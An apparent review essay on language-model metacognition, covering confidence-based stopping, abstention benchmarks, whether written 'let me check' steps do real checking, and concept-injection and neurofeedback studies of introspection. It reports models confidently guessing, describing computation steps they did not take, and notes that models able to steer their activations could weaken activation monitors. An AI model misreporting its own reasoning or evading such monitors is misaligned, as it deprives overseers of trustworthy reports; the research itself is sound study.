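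The ratings did help the harness decide when to stop. When it accepted the first attempt, that attempt was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when it stopped at random. The benefit was concentrated on problems where the model had expressed doubt. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low ratings and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those with high ratings.

However, the ratings seem to depend mostly on the problem, not the particular attempt. Their standard deviation was typically 0.048 across attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.270 between problems. A program that only recognised hard problems might therefore do nearly as well, so the harness is not strong evidence of self-knowledge. The method also may not suit every model. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed every test of calibration and discrimination, and the only one for which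 Cao and colleagues report gains.

### Stopping when the answer is already there

A program can also get its signal from a model's activations instead of asking the model for a rating. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied models that reach an answer partway through their written reasoning and then keep going. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether each intermediate answer was right. Its predictions were accurate and well calibrated, and it could make them before the model had finished writing the answer.

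Zhang and colleagues then used the classifier to stop the models' reasoning once it assigned an answer a high enough probability of being right. This cut the text the models generated by 24% without lowering their accuracy.

The models therefore did not fully use information that their activations contained. But the classifier was trained on marked answers, so its success does not show that the models could have used this information unaided. Training may also have done little to encourage stopping. If it rewards only the final answer, a model is not penalized for continuing after it has found the right one.

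### Questions without an answer

When a question has no definite answer, a model should act on its doubt by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give and mentions the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model succeeds if it points out the problem, expresses uncertainty or says that it cannot answer.

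Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models got more answerable problems right, but they declined to answer 24% less often on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. When a problem lacked necessary information, the models often made it up and solved the resulting problem. Allowing one of them, s1.1, to reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not make it decline more often, and on one dataset it declined less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

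The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This may be monitoring without control, but some of the doubts may have had little to do with the question, because s1.1's developers had optimised it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. Counting the doubts as abstentions also made the models appear to decline more answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

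All the models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or earlier, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The models also wrote at least as much reasoning about the unanswerable questions.

Some of the latest commercial models decline far more often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Every question offered four answers and the option to abstain. In one version, one of the four answers was right, and in the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced it. The table gives the results for five of the models. The accuracy figures are approximate and were calculated from their published rates.

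| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when answering, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake when the right answer is among the options. That seems too harsh, because a model that doesn't know which option is right has a good reason to abstain. Astra answered only 37% of these questions but got about 92% of the ones it answered right, which suggests it chose fairly well which ones to answer. Sol answered nearly all of them and was wrong about 40% of the time.

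Astra did much worse at detecting that the right answer had been removed. If its earlier answers had reflected real knowledge, it should have abstained almost every time once they were gone, but it chose a wrong option in 26% of its responses. It may have been picking whichever option seemed most plausible and abstaining when none stood out. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. No expert checked the questions, so some of the options counted as wrong may be defensible.

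Some newer models are much more willing to decline to answer, but it is less clear that they have become better at recognising questions with no right answer. The two benchmarks are hard to compare directly because the Arctic questions included a reminder that the model could abstain, and most ordinary questions don't.

### How often leading models guess

On ordinary factual questions, leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark covering subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

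$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator is all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, its rate is 200/400, or 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

Artificial Analysis published the rate below for GPT-6.2 Astra with *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other rates are the firm's figures from late October.

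| Model | Reasoning effort | Month (2026) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score was only 46 because it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its figures imply that it got only about 59% of the questions right, but also that it got only about 5% wrong.

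A model can give a wrong answer without having any doubt to act on. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models gave false answers with high certainty across a range of tasks. The rate of wrong answers therefore combines failures of monitoring with failures of control, as does the score in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery.

It can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become worse since September.

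### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because training and tests reward guessing. Most popular benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday will earn a point about once in 365 tries, while answering "I don't know" will never earn one. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

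A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-k(1-p).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. A one-point penalty, as in the net score for AA-Omniscience, makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A three-point penalty raises this threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold $t$ for answering in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error.

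The same logic applies to reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, declining six times and guessing twice. If one guess is right, the update makes guessing more likely. If both are wrong, all eight attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Declining never scores higher than guessing, so over many problems it should become rarer, however good the model is at detecting its own ignorance.

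Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence of this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. For most kinds of unanswerable question, the model abstained more often after training on example answers and then on people's preferences. It abstained less often after the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable results.

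But rewards seem to be only part of the explanation. On questions that left out necessary information, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage of training, while the model was learning from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of these examples involved missing information. A model that always sees questions followed by confident answers may learn to answer confidently itself.

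At least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate, one more wrong answer would lower its score about 1.4 times as much as one more right answer would raise it, so the model would do best to answer only when it was at least 59% sure. That is stricter than the net score, and much stricter than a test of accuracy alone.

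### A missing capacity or a trained habit?

If models guess because they cannot detect their own ignorance, changing the incentives will not help much. But if guessing is a habit, instructions or a modest amount of training should reduce it without making the model also decline questions it could answer.

The simplest evidence that models answer unanswerable questions out of habit is that instructions help them decline. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer. With it, both ordinary and reasoning models declined more unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly. The prompt did not identify which questions were unanswerable, so the models must already have been able to recognise some of them. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic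 inability to reason about uncertainty.

Training can have a large effect even on a small model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning to decline unanswerable questions and explain why it could not answer them. It matched or beat much larger models on such questions. Larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at these questions, which would make sense if ordinary training does little to teach this behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that a reward for efficient reasoning also helps. This may be because a model that reasons less has less opportunity to invent the missing facts.

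Models do use their confidence to some extent, since in Kumaran's experiments it usually predicted whether they would submit an answer or say "I don't know".

A model may decline more often without having learned anything about itself. Training could simply make it less willing to answer any question, whether or not it would have got it right. The Arctic results suggest that ChatGPT Astra was more selective than this, because the answers it gave were far more accurate than those of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Some of that difference may come from greater knowledge. But if Astra knew at least as many of the answers as Sol, it would have correctly answered more than a third of the questions it declined, compared with 92% of those it answered.

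Sol may have had similar information about its own reliability and made little use of it. In Dai and Wang's tests, the older GPT-5.2's confidence ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, so OpenAI's models had a usable signal before they began to decline questions often. Most of the guessing on factual questions therefore more likely came from a trained habit. That habit explains less of the results on the Arctic questions with the right answer removed. Astra was already willing to abstain, but it apparently often didn't notice that it should.

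## When a model writes that it is checking its work, is it?

Many models often appear to doubt their work, writing phrases such as "wait, let me check" in their reasoning. Sometimes a real check follows and finds a mistake. But people write such phrases too, so a model could learn to write them without learning to check.

### Skills that people rarely write down

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who has also worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, gives a reason to expect models to write that they are checking their work without having the habit of checking it. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* (2026), Herd argues that people catch many of their errors with skills they no longer notice. A student may at first consciously think "I should look for errors in how I set this up". After enough practice, the student checks quickly and without words, much as an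 expert skier no longer thinks about each movement.

Text therefore contains little trace of these skills. Every sentence shows grammar, some passages show reasoning, and very few show how the writer managed that reasoning. A model that learns from text should learn them in that order. Reinforcement learning could make up for the lack of examples, but Herd suspects that it mostly selects among skills the model already has, which is the sharpening view.

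If the argument is right, models should know the phrases and procedures for checking, because people write those down, but should be bad at knowing when to use them. Herd thinks much of the skill lies in remembering to check at the right moment. But the argument is a weak reason to think models must lack this ability, because reinforcement learning can reward a useful check even if nobody ever described the habit.

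### People and models on the same problems

Herd's main evidence is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* by Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), which compares human and machine reasoning. They collected written reasoning from 18 models and recorded people thinking aloud about 30 problems, which 15 of the models also attempted. The problems were ten story problems with a definite answer, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten open-ended case analyses.

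GPT-4.1 then searched the 1,346 human transcripts and 450 model texts for 28 elements of reasoning and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Five of the elements are metacognitive: assessing one's own knowledge, reading the situation, choosing a strategy, managing goals, and judging whether the whole approach is working. Checking a single step and going back to correct one are separate elements.

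Herd takes the study to show that people spend much more time than models thinking about their own thinking. The paper's revised version supports a narrower claim, that people clearly led only on self-awareness and awareness of the situation. Models scored higher than people on checking steps (0.67 against 0.41) and on judging the approach (0.94 against 0.61). In a rough calculation from the published averages, the five metacognitive elements make up about 20% of the total score for people and 16% for models.

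Even these comparisons are shaky. A longer text has more chances to show any element, and the researchers corrected for this only by dividing by the logarithm of length. Making a 1,500-character text ten times as long lowers its score by only about a quarter. People who think aloud also tend to skip well-practised steps. If Herd is right that human checking is mostly automatic, recordings of people thinking aloud would miss much of it, just as text does.

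The self-awareness category also includes things that are not metacognition in the sense used here. In a problem about a friend who is slow to answer messages, one participant explained that "timely texting is important to me", and GPT-4.1 marked the passage as self-awareness. The participant is describing their feelings, which has little to do with monitoring their reasoning.

The stronger finding is that models checked steps and judged their approach much less on the case analyses than on the story problems, whereas people did both about equally often on the two kinds of problem. People also attended to their goals slightly more on the case analyses, while models did so much less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from training on problems with checkable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute. This fits Herd's prediction, since nothing but self-monitoring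 will catch a mistake on the open-ended problems.

Failure was also easier to recognise in people than in models. People's average score for logical coherence was 1.81 when they reached a right answer and 1.02 when they did not. For models, the difference was only 0.18, so their wrong reasoning reads almost as smoothly as their right reasoning.

Herd concludes that models have useful habits but fail to use them unprompted. To test this, Li and colleagues found the sequence of elements most typical of successful reasoning on each type of problem. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each sequence into instructions, which they put in front of new problems. For a dilemma, the model had to separate the competing positions, think of possible resolutions, and then follow each one to its consequences.

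The five most accurate of the 15 models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, including 18.8 on dilemmas. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points across all problems, perhaps because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. The biggest gains are the least reliable because, when a problem had no verifiable answer, the judge compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may have made the responses resemble Claude's rather than improving them. The 5.9-point gain on well-structured problems is better evidence that these models had abilities they were not using.

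### Does reflection change the answer?

Counting checks does not show whether they accomplish anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this more directly, by looking at what happens when a model keeps reasoning after it has reached an answer. It covered eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 attempts per model. A language model picked out the lines that stated a possible answer, and people who reviewed 426 of its selections judged 94% of them correct. The study counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

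More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer the model already had or another correct one. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what good monitoring would produce.

These figures make reflection look more useless than it was. When most first answers are right, a perfect checker would also confirm most of them. A fairer measure is the share of first-answer errors that reflection repairs, after subtracting any right answers it spoils:

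$$\text{net repair}=\frac{a_{\text{final}}-a_{\text{first}}}{1-a_{\text{first}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Kang and colleagues also built a detector that stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it had stated an answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which implies a net repair of about 20%. On the easiest of the five sets, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so reflection had repaired more than half of the errors. Some of the drop may be due to mistakes by the detector, but the model was evidently doing more than going through the motions.

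The measure also leaves out every error that a model catches before it first states an answer. In a long solution, most of the useful checking may happen before that point.

The results of their training experiments are harder to explain in other ways. They took reasoning from stronger models, cut it off after the first, second and up to the sixth stated answer, and trained two smaller models on each version. Training on the version with the most reflection raised accuracy by about four points compared with the version with the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.3 and 0.1. Training on more reflection apparently made the models better at solving problems but not at noticing their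 own mistakes.

### Changes of direction

Reasoning models sometimes abandon one approach partway through and try another, which looks like sudden insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to identify such changes in more than a million pieces of written reasoning, and found them in about 6%. Most of the pieces came from small Qwen and Llama models that the researchers were training by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics or the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour.

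The smallest model was right in 2.6% of attempts with a change and 16.4% of those without, but this comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics alone, it was right in 14% of attempts with a change and 33% of those without. In the crosswords, attempts with a change did better, 20% against 10%, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue, the difference could be due to chance.

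The mathematics gap shrank to about eight points when they compared attempts at the same problem. A model may change direction because its first approach was failing, so the remaining gap does not necessarily mean that changing direction was a mistake. To know whether the change helped, we would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro came closer to this by prompting a change themselves. After a model had finished an attempt, they ran the problem again with a sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about twice as many wrong answers becoming right as right answers becoming wrong. The gains were larger where the model's token probabilities had shown more uncertainty. All the wordings they tried asked for reconsideration, so part of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning rather than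 from the request to check.

So these models could benefit from a second look, but their own changes of direction did not reliably give them one.

### Training a model to criticise itself

Kang and colleagues found that training models on more examples of successful correction did not make them more likely to correct their mistakes. They varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of problems whose worked reasoning included a correction. In every version, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at roughly 4% to 6%.

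Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, had more success by teaching criticism as a separate task. They started with two models, of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. Asked to criticise their own solutions to competition problems, the smaller model never wrote an informative critique and the larger did so 8.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues then built training examples as follows:

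1. A stronger model solves a problem.
2. A model that knows whether the answer is right writes a critique, with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
3. If the answer was wrong, a model uses the critique to try again, and the researchers discard the example if the new answer is also wrong.
4. The smaller model trains on the critiques and revisions, along with some ordinary solutions, 1,730 examples in all.

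When the trained model is in use, nobody tells it whether its answer is right. It writes an answer, criticises a summary of that answer, and then revises the answer. It stops when it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit of one to three rounds. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | Before training | Trained without critiques | Trained with critiques, first answer | Trained with critiques, final answer |
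|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, AIME | 56.7% | 57.1% | 57.3% | 66.4% |
| 7 billion weights, GPQA | 20.7% | 24.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 32 billion weights, AIME | 72.1% | 74.6% | 77.7% | 79.8% |

The first row is good evidence that a model can learn to correct itself. Critique training barely changed the smaller model's first answers to the competition problems, and nearly all the gain came from the rounds of criticism. In the larger model, most of the gain came from better first answers, as Kang and colleagues would have expected. The competition has only 30 problems, so the final two points amount to less than one problem on average.

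The GPQA row is harder to interpret. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, more than the untrained model got. Some of the improvement may come from giving answers in a usable form. A second pass without training also raised the larger model's GPQA score, from 50.5% to 63.6%, close to the 66.3% it reached with critique training.

This training probably worked partly because the model criticises a short summary and doesn't see the long working that misled it. Cao and colleagues' harness hides earlier working on a retry for the same reason. The critiques in training also came from a model that knew the right verdict, so they linked signs of trouble to actual errors more reliably than ordinary written reasoning does.

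### How to test a checking step

None of this shows whether a particular "let me check" affected what the model wrote next. To find out, researchers can change the text and let the model continue. Suppose a model counting pens writes "12 × 8 = 96", followed by "Wait, let me check. Yes, 96", and then subtracts 15 to get 81.

The first test is to plant an error. The researcher changes 96 to 86, cuts the text after "let me check", and has the model continue. A model that recalculates should write 96, while one that only imitates a check will probably write "Yes, 86" and finish with 71.

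Another intervention is to remove the check and see whether the final answer gets worse. The answer would not get worse on this problem, because the original calculation was right. Removing the check is informative only across many attempts, some of which contain errors that the check could catch.

The researcher can also edit the check so that it replaces 96 with 86. If the model still answers 81, the written check had no influence on the answer. If it answers 71, the check did influence the answer, though it may not be a good check. Li and colleagues propose this kind of test because most existing tests apply to a whole piece of reasoning and cannot show which parts the model relied on.

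Researchers have used the first method most. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6, inserted them into the reasoning of other models, and checked whether those models recovered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a similar procedure, altering one step of a solution that had led to a right answer. The model could then follow the error to a wrong answer, fix the error (which happened 27% of the time), or reach the right answer without any visible correction. In the last case, the altered step did not determine the answer, so the model may have worked it out some other way.

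A correction rate of 27% is hard to judge without a control. Researchers should also count how often the same model objects when it continues from solutions with no planted error. If it objected to 25% of the correct steps, its corrections would be mostly habit, but if it objected to only 2%, it would be detecting some of the planted errors.

Planted errors may also be easier for a model to catch than its own. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its own mistakes are usually more probable to it than a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6. Success at finding planted errors is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a model checks its own work.

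*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) inserted statements of low confidence into the reasoning of four models and generated 27,568 continuations. The inserted doubt made the models more likely to abandon a mistaken line of reasoning. They failed to correct themselves mainly because they did not notice their errors, but even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

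This is close to what Herd predicted. Expressions of doubt do affect what these models write next, and can help when someone else inserts them in the right place, but the models are bad at placing them there themselves. That would also explain why it helps to tell the models to reconsider.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what current models compute. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from models' activations which reasoning was wrong, even when the models expressed high confidence in it. So a model that writes no check may still have had some internal sign of the error.

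### Do these findings apply to current models?

Most of these experiments used models that were small or came out in 2025 or earlier. Even the November 2026 study used four older models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Herd expected the gap between people and models to narrow soon, and thought that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 already planned better than the models Li and colleagues had tested. The exact percentages may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

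The mathematical results of October 2026 are indirect evidence that newer models do catch errors. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. If it never caught a mistake, it would produce an error-free proof only about once in 23,000 attempts. OpenAI's model succeeded on roughly 9% of its problems, usually as a single agent working from a single prompt. Either it makes mistakes on far fewer than 1% of steps, or it finds and repairs many of them. Programs that it ran while working may also have helped, in which case its success was partly due to the whole system rather than the model's own monitoring.

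In the recent TasteVal experiments, however, Claude Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether an improvement was real, and Claude Opus 5 showed some of its best habits only when the software made it think for longer.

The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that monitoring depends on the type of problem. Reinforcement learning rewards checks that raise the score, so it should improve checking most in mathematics and programming. In a case analysis or a research plan, a fluent mistake may score as well as a sound argument, so training rewards noticing flaws much less directly. A model that reliably catches its errors in a proof could still write "let me check" in a policy memo and miss the errors there.

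## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Chatbots usually give a fluent answer when asked how they solved a problem, but the answer is weak evidence that they observed their own internal states. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts and of language models. A model can therefore state correctly that it is a neural network without inspecting itself, much as people know they have a liver without ever having seen it.

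A model's description of how it reached an answer can be wrong. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used many internal mechanisms, including one that put the sum near 92, but it described steps it had not taken. When it multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, its description matched its internal computation.

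A reader cannot tell from the wording whether a model's description of its internal state is true. To check the description, an experimenter has to know the state from another source, for example by inducing that state in the model.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this approach, called concept injection, on Claude models at Anthropic. It works as follows:

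1. The researcher records the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread."
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The remaining list of numbers, a vector, stands for the concept of bread.
3. A new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
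4. While the model reads the question and answers, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of computation in the network.
5. Another model judges the answer.

The prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection, so someone who read only the prompt could only guess. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model strongly injected with the concept of bread will soon write about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something was odd. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then claimed a detection.

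Across 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A successful report is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If half of all trials contained an injection, a successful report would make an injection at least 87% likely, while the lack of one would lower the chance only from 50% to about 45%.

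After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had affected its wording, even though the model did not report it. Stronger injections could overwhelm the model. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me."

Even successful reports may be partly made up. Opus 4.1 often described what an injected thought felt like, but Lindsey warns that the experiment cannot verify such details. The model also needed to know what to look for. When the prompt only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

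### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found this in small models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They measured how much an injection shifted a model towards "yes" on questions about injected thoughts and on factual questions whose correct answer was "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. Small models can therefore give reports that look accurate without any access to the state they are reporting.

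This bias does not seem to explain the results for Opus 4.1. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking the model unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it had detected nothing. If an injection had only made the model more likely to mention bread, it could then do so without claiming a detection, but Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections. Hahami and colleagues accept that the bias may not arise in much larger models.

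Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the explanation in another way, using the open model Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23% of the pairs, which couldn't happen if detection depended only on a push towards "yes". They also found that one direction in the activations accounts for a good part of the differences in detection, so a simple bias may still explain part of the result.

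### What sets off a detection

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma detects an injection. Some internal features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and different carriers respond to different concepts. They all suppress another group of features, called gates, which make the model answer "no" by default. The model reports an injection only when the carriers have suppressed the gates enough. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

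Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same separation in large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Opus 4.1 did better, since its 20% includes only answers that named the right concept. But naming the concept is less impressive than detecting it, because adding a bread vector makes almost any model more likely to write "bread". Detection also requires the model to register that the activations do not fit the context.

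Models' ability to detect injected concepts is a little surprising, since ordinary training doesn't include injections. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and about 40% of trials without one. In OLMo, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false alarms stayed common after training on example answers. They almost disappeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The subject of the pairs made little difference, but when Macar and colleagues reversed them, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, the model could no longer distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

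Later training can also hide the ability. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made Gemma deny injections too. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Theia Vogel's blog post *qwen introspection* (vgel.me) describes a similar obstacle in a small Qwen model, which had learned that it could not introspect and so gave uninformative answers when asked directly.

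Training can also produce this ability. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts that had not appeared in its training. This makes the behaviour weaker evidence of a general capacity, because the training may have built a mechanism that only names injected concepts.

### How hard is it to detect a disturbance?

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., 2026) used a task that avoids the bias towards "yes". The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo nine short sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple, separate classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

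| Stage of OLMo | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Fully pretrained | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier scored well above the 11.1% expected from guessing, even on a network with random weights, so the architecture itself carries traces of a disturbance forward. Early in pretraining, this information was easy to find, but the model could not report it. Later in pretraining, the model could report a disturbance at the first layer, but when the disturbance came six layers further on, the fully pretrained model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

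*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly found that classifiers could recover information about an intervention when the model's own reports were unreliable.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on such a task may require very little. They seem right, though an obvious trace can still cause a true report. Their conclusion mainly limits what we can infer from success, since a model that can locate a disturbance four times as large as its typical activations may still be unable to report something subtler, such as why it preferred one answer to another. The experiment also suggests that preference training does not create all of the ability, since OLMo could locate a disturbance before that training. Preference training may add the habit of answering "no" when nothing has happened.

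### Learning to read an internal signal

Neurofeedback avoids planting anything in the model. The name comes from experiments in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models, using sentences that describe moral or immoral acts. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence at one layer to get a vector $\bar h$, chose a direction $w$, and gave the sentence the label

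$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot\bar h>c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a cut-off. The prompt showed the model many sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant. The model then had to label a new sentence, which amounts to reporting whether its own activations were high or low along the chosen direction.

The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was most accurate when reporting its activations along a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It was less accurate for directions without an obvious meaning, though it did better on those along which its activations varied most. It did much worse overall than an ideal observer could. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activations. If models could also change their activations at will, tools that monitor those activations for signs of harmful behaviour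 would become less reliable. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this may not be a threat yet.

### Could the model have guessed the label from the text?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the best critique of these experiments. The sentence "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" clearly describes something morally wrong. If the label mostly depends on whether a sentence describes immoral behavior, the model can learn this pattern from the examples and apply it to the next sentence without observing its activations in the intended sense.

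They tested this by shuffling the moral labels before finding the direction that separates them. This produced an arbitrary direction in the activations with no link to morality, which a model with access to its own activations could in principle still report. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For the directions without an obvious meaning, they trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representations of the words, before it had processed them in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

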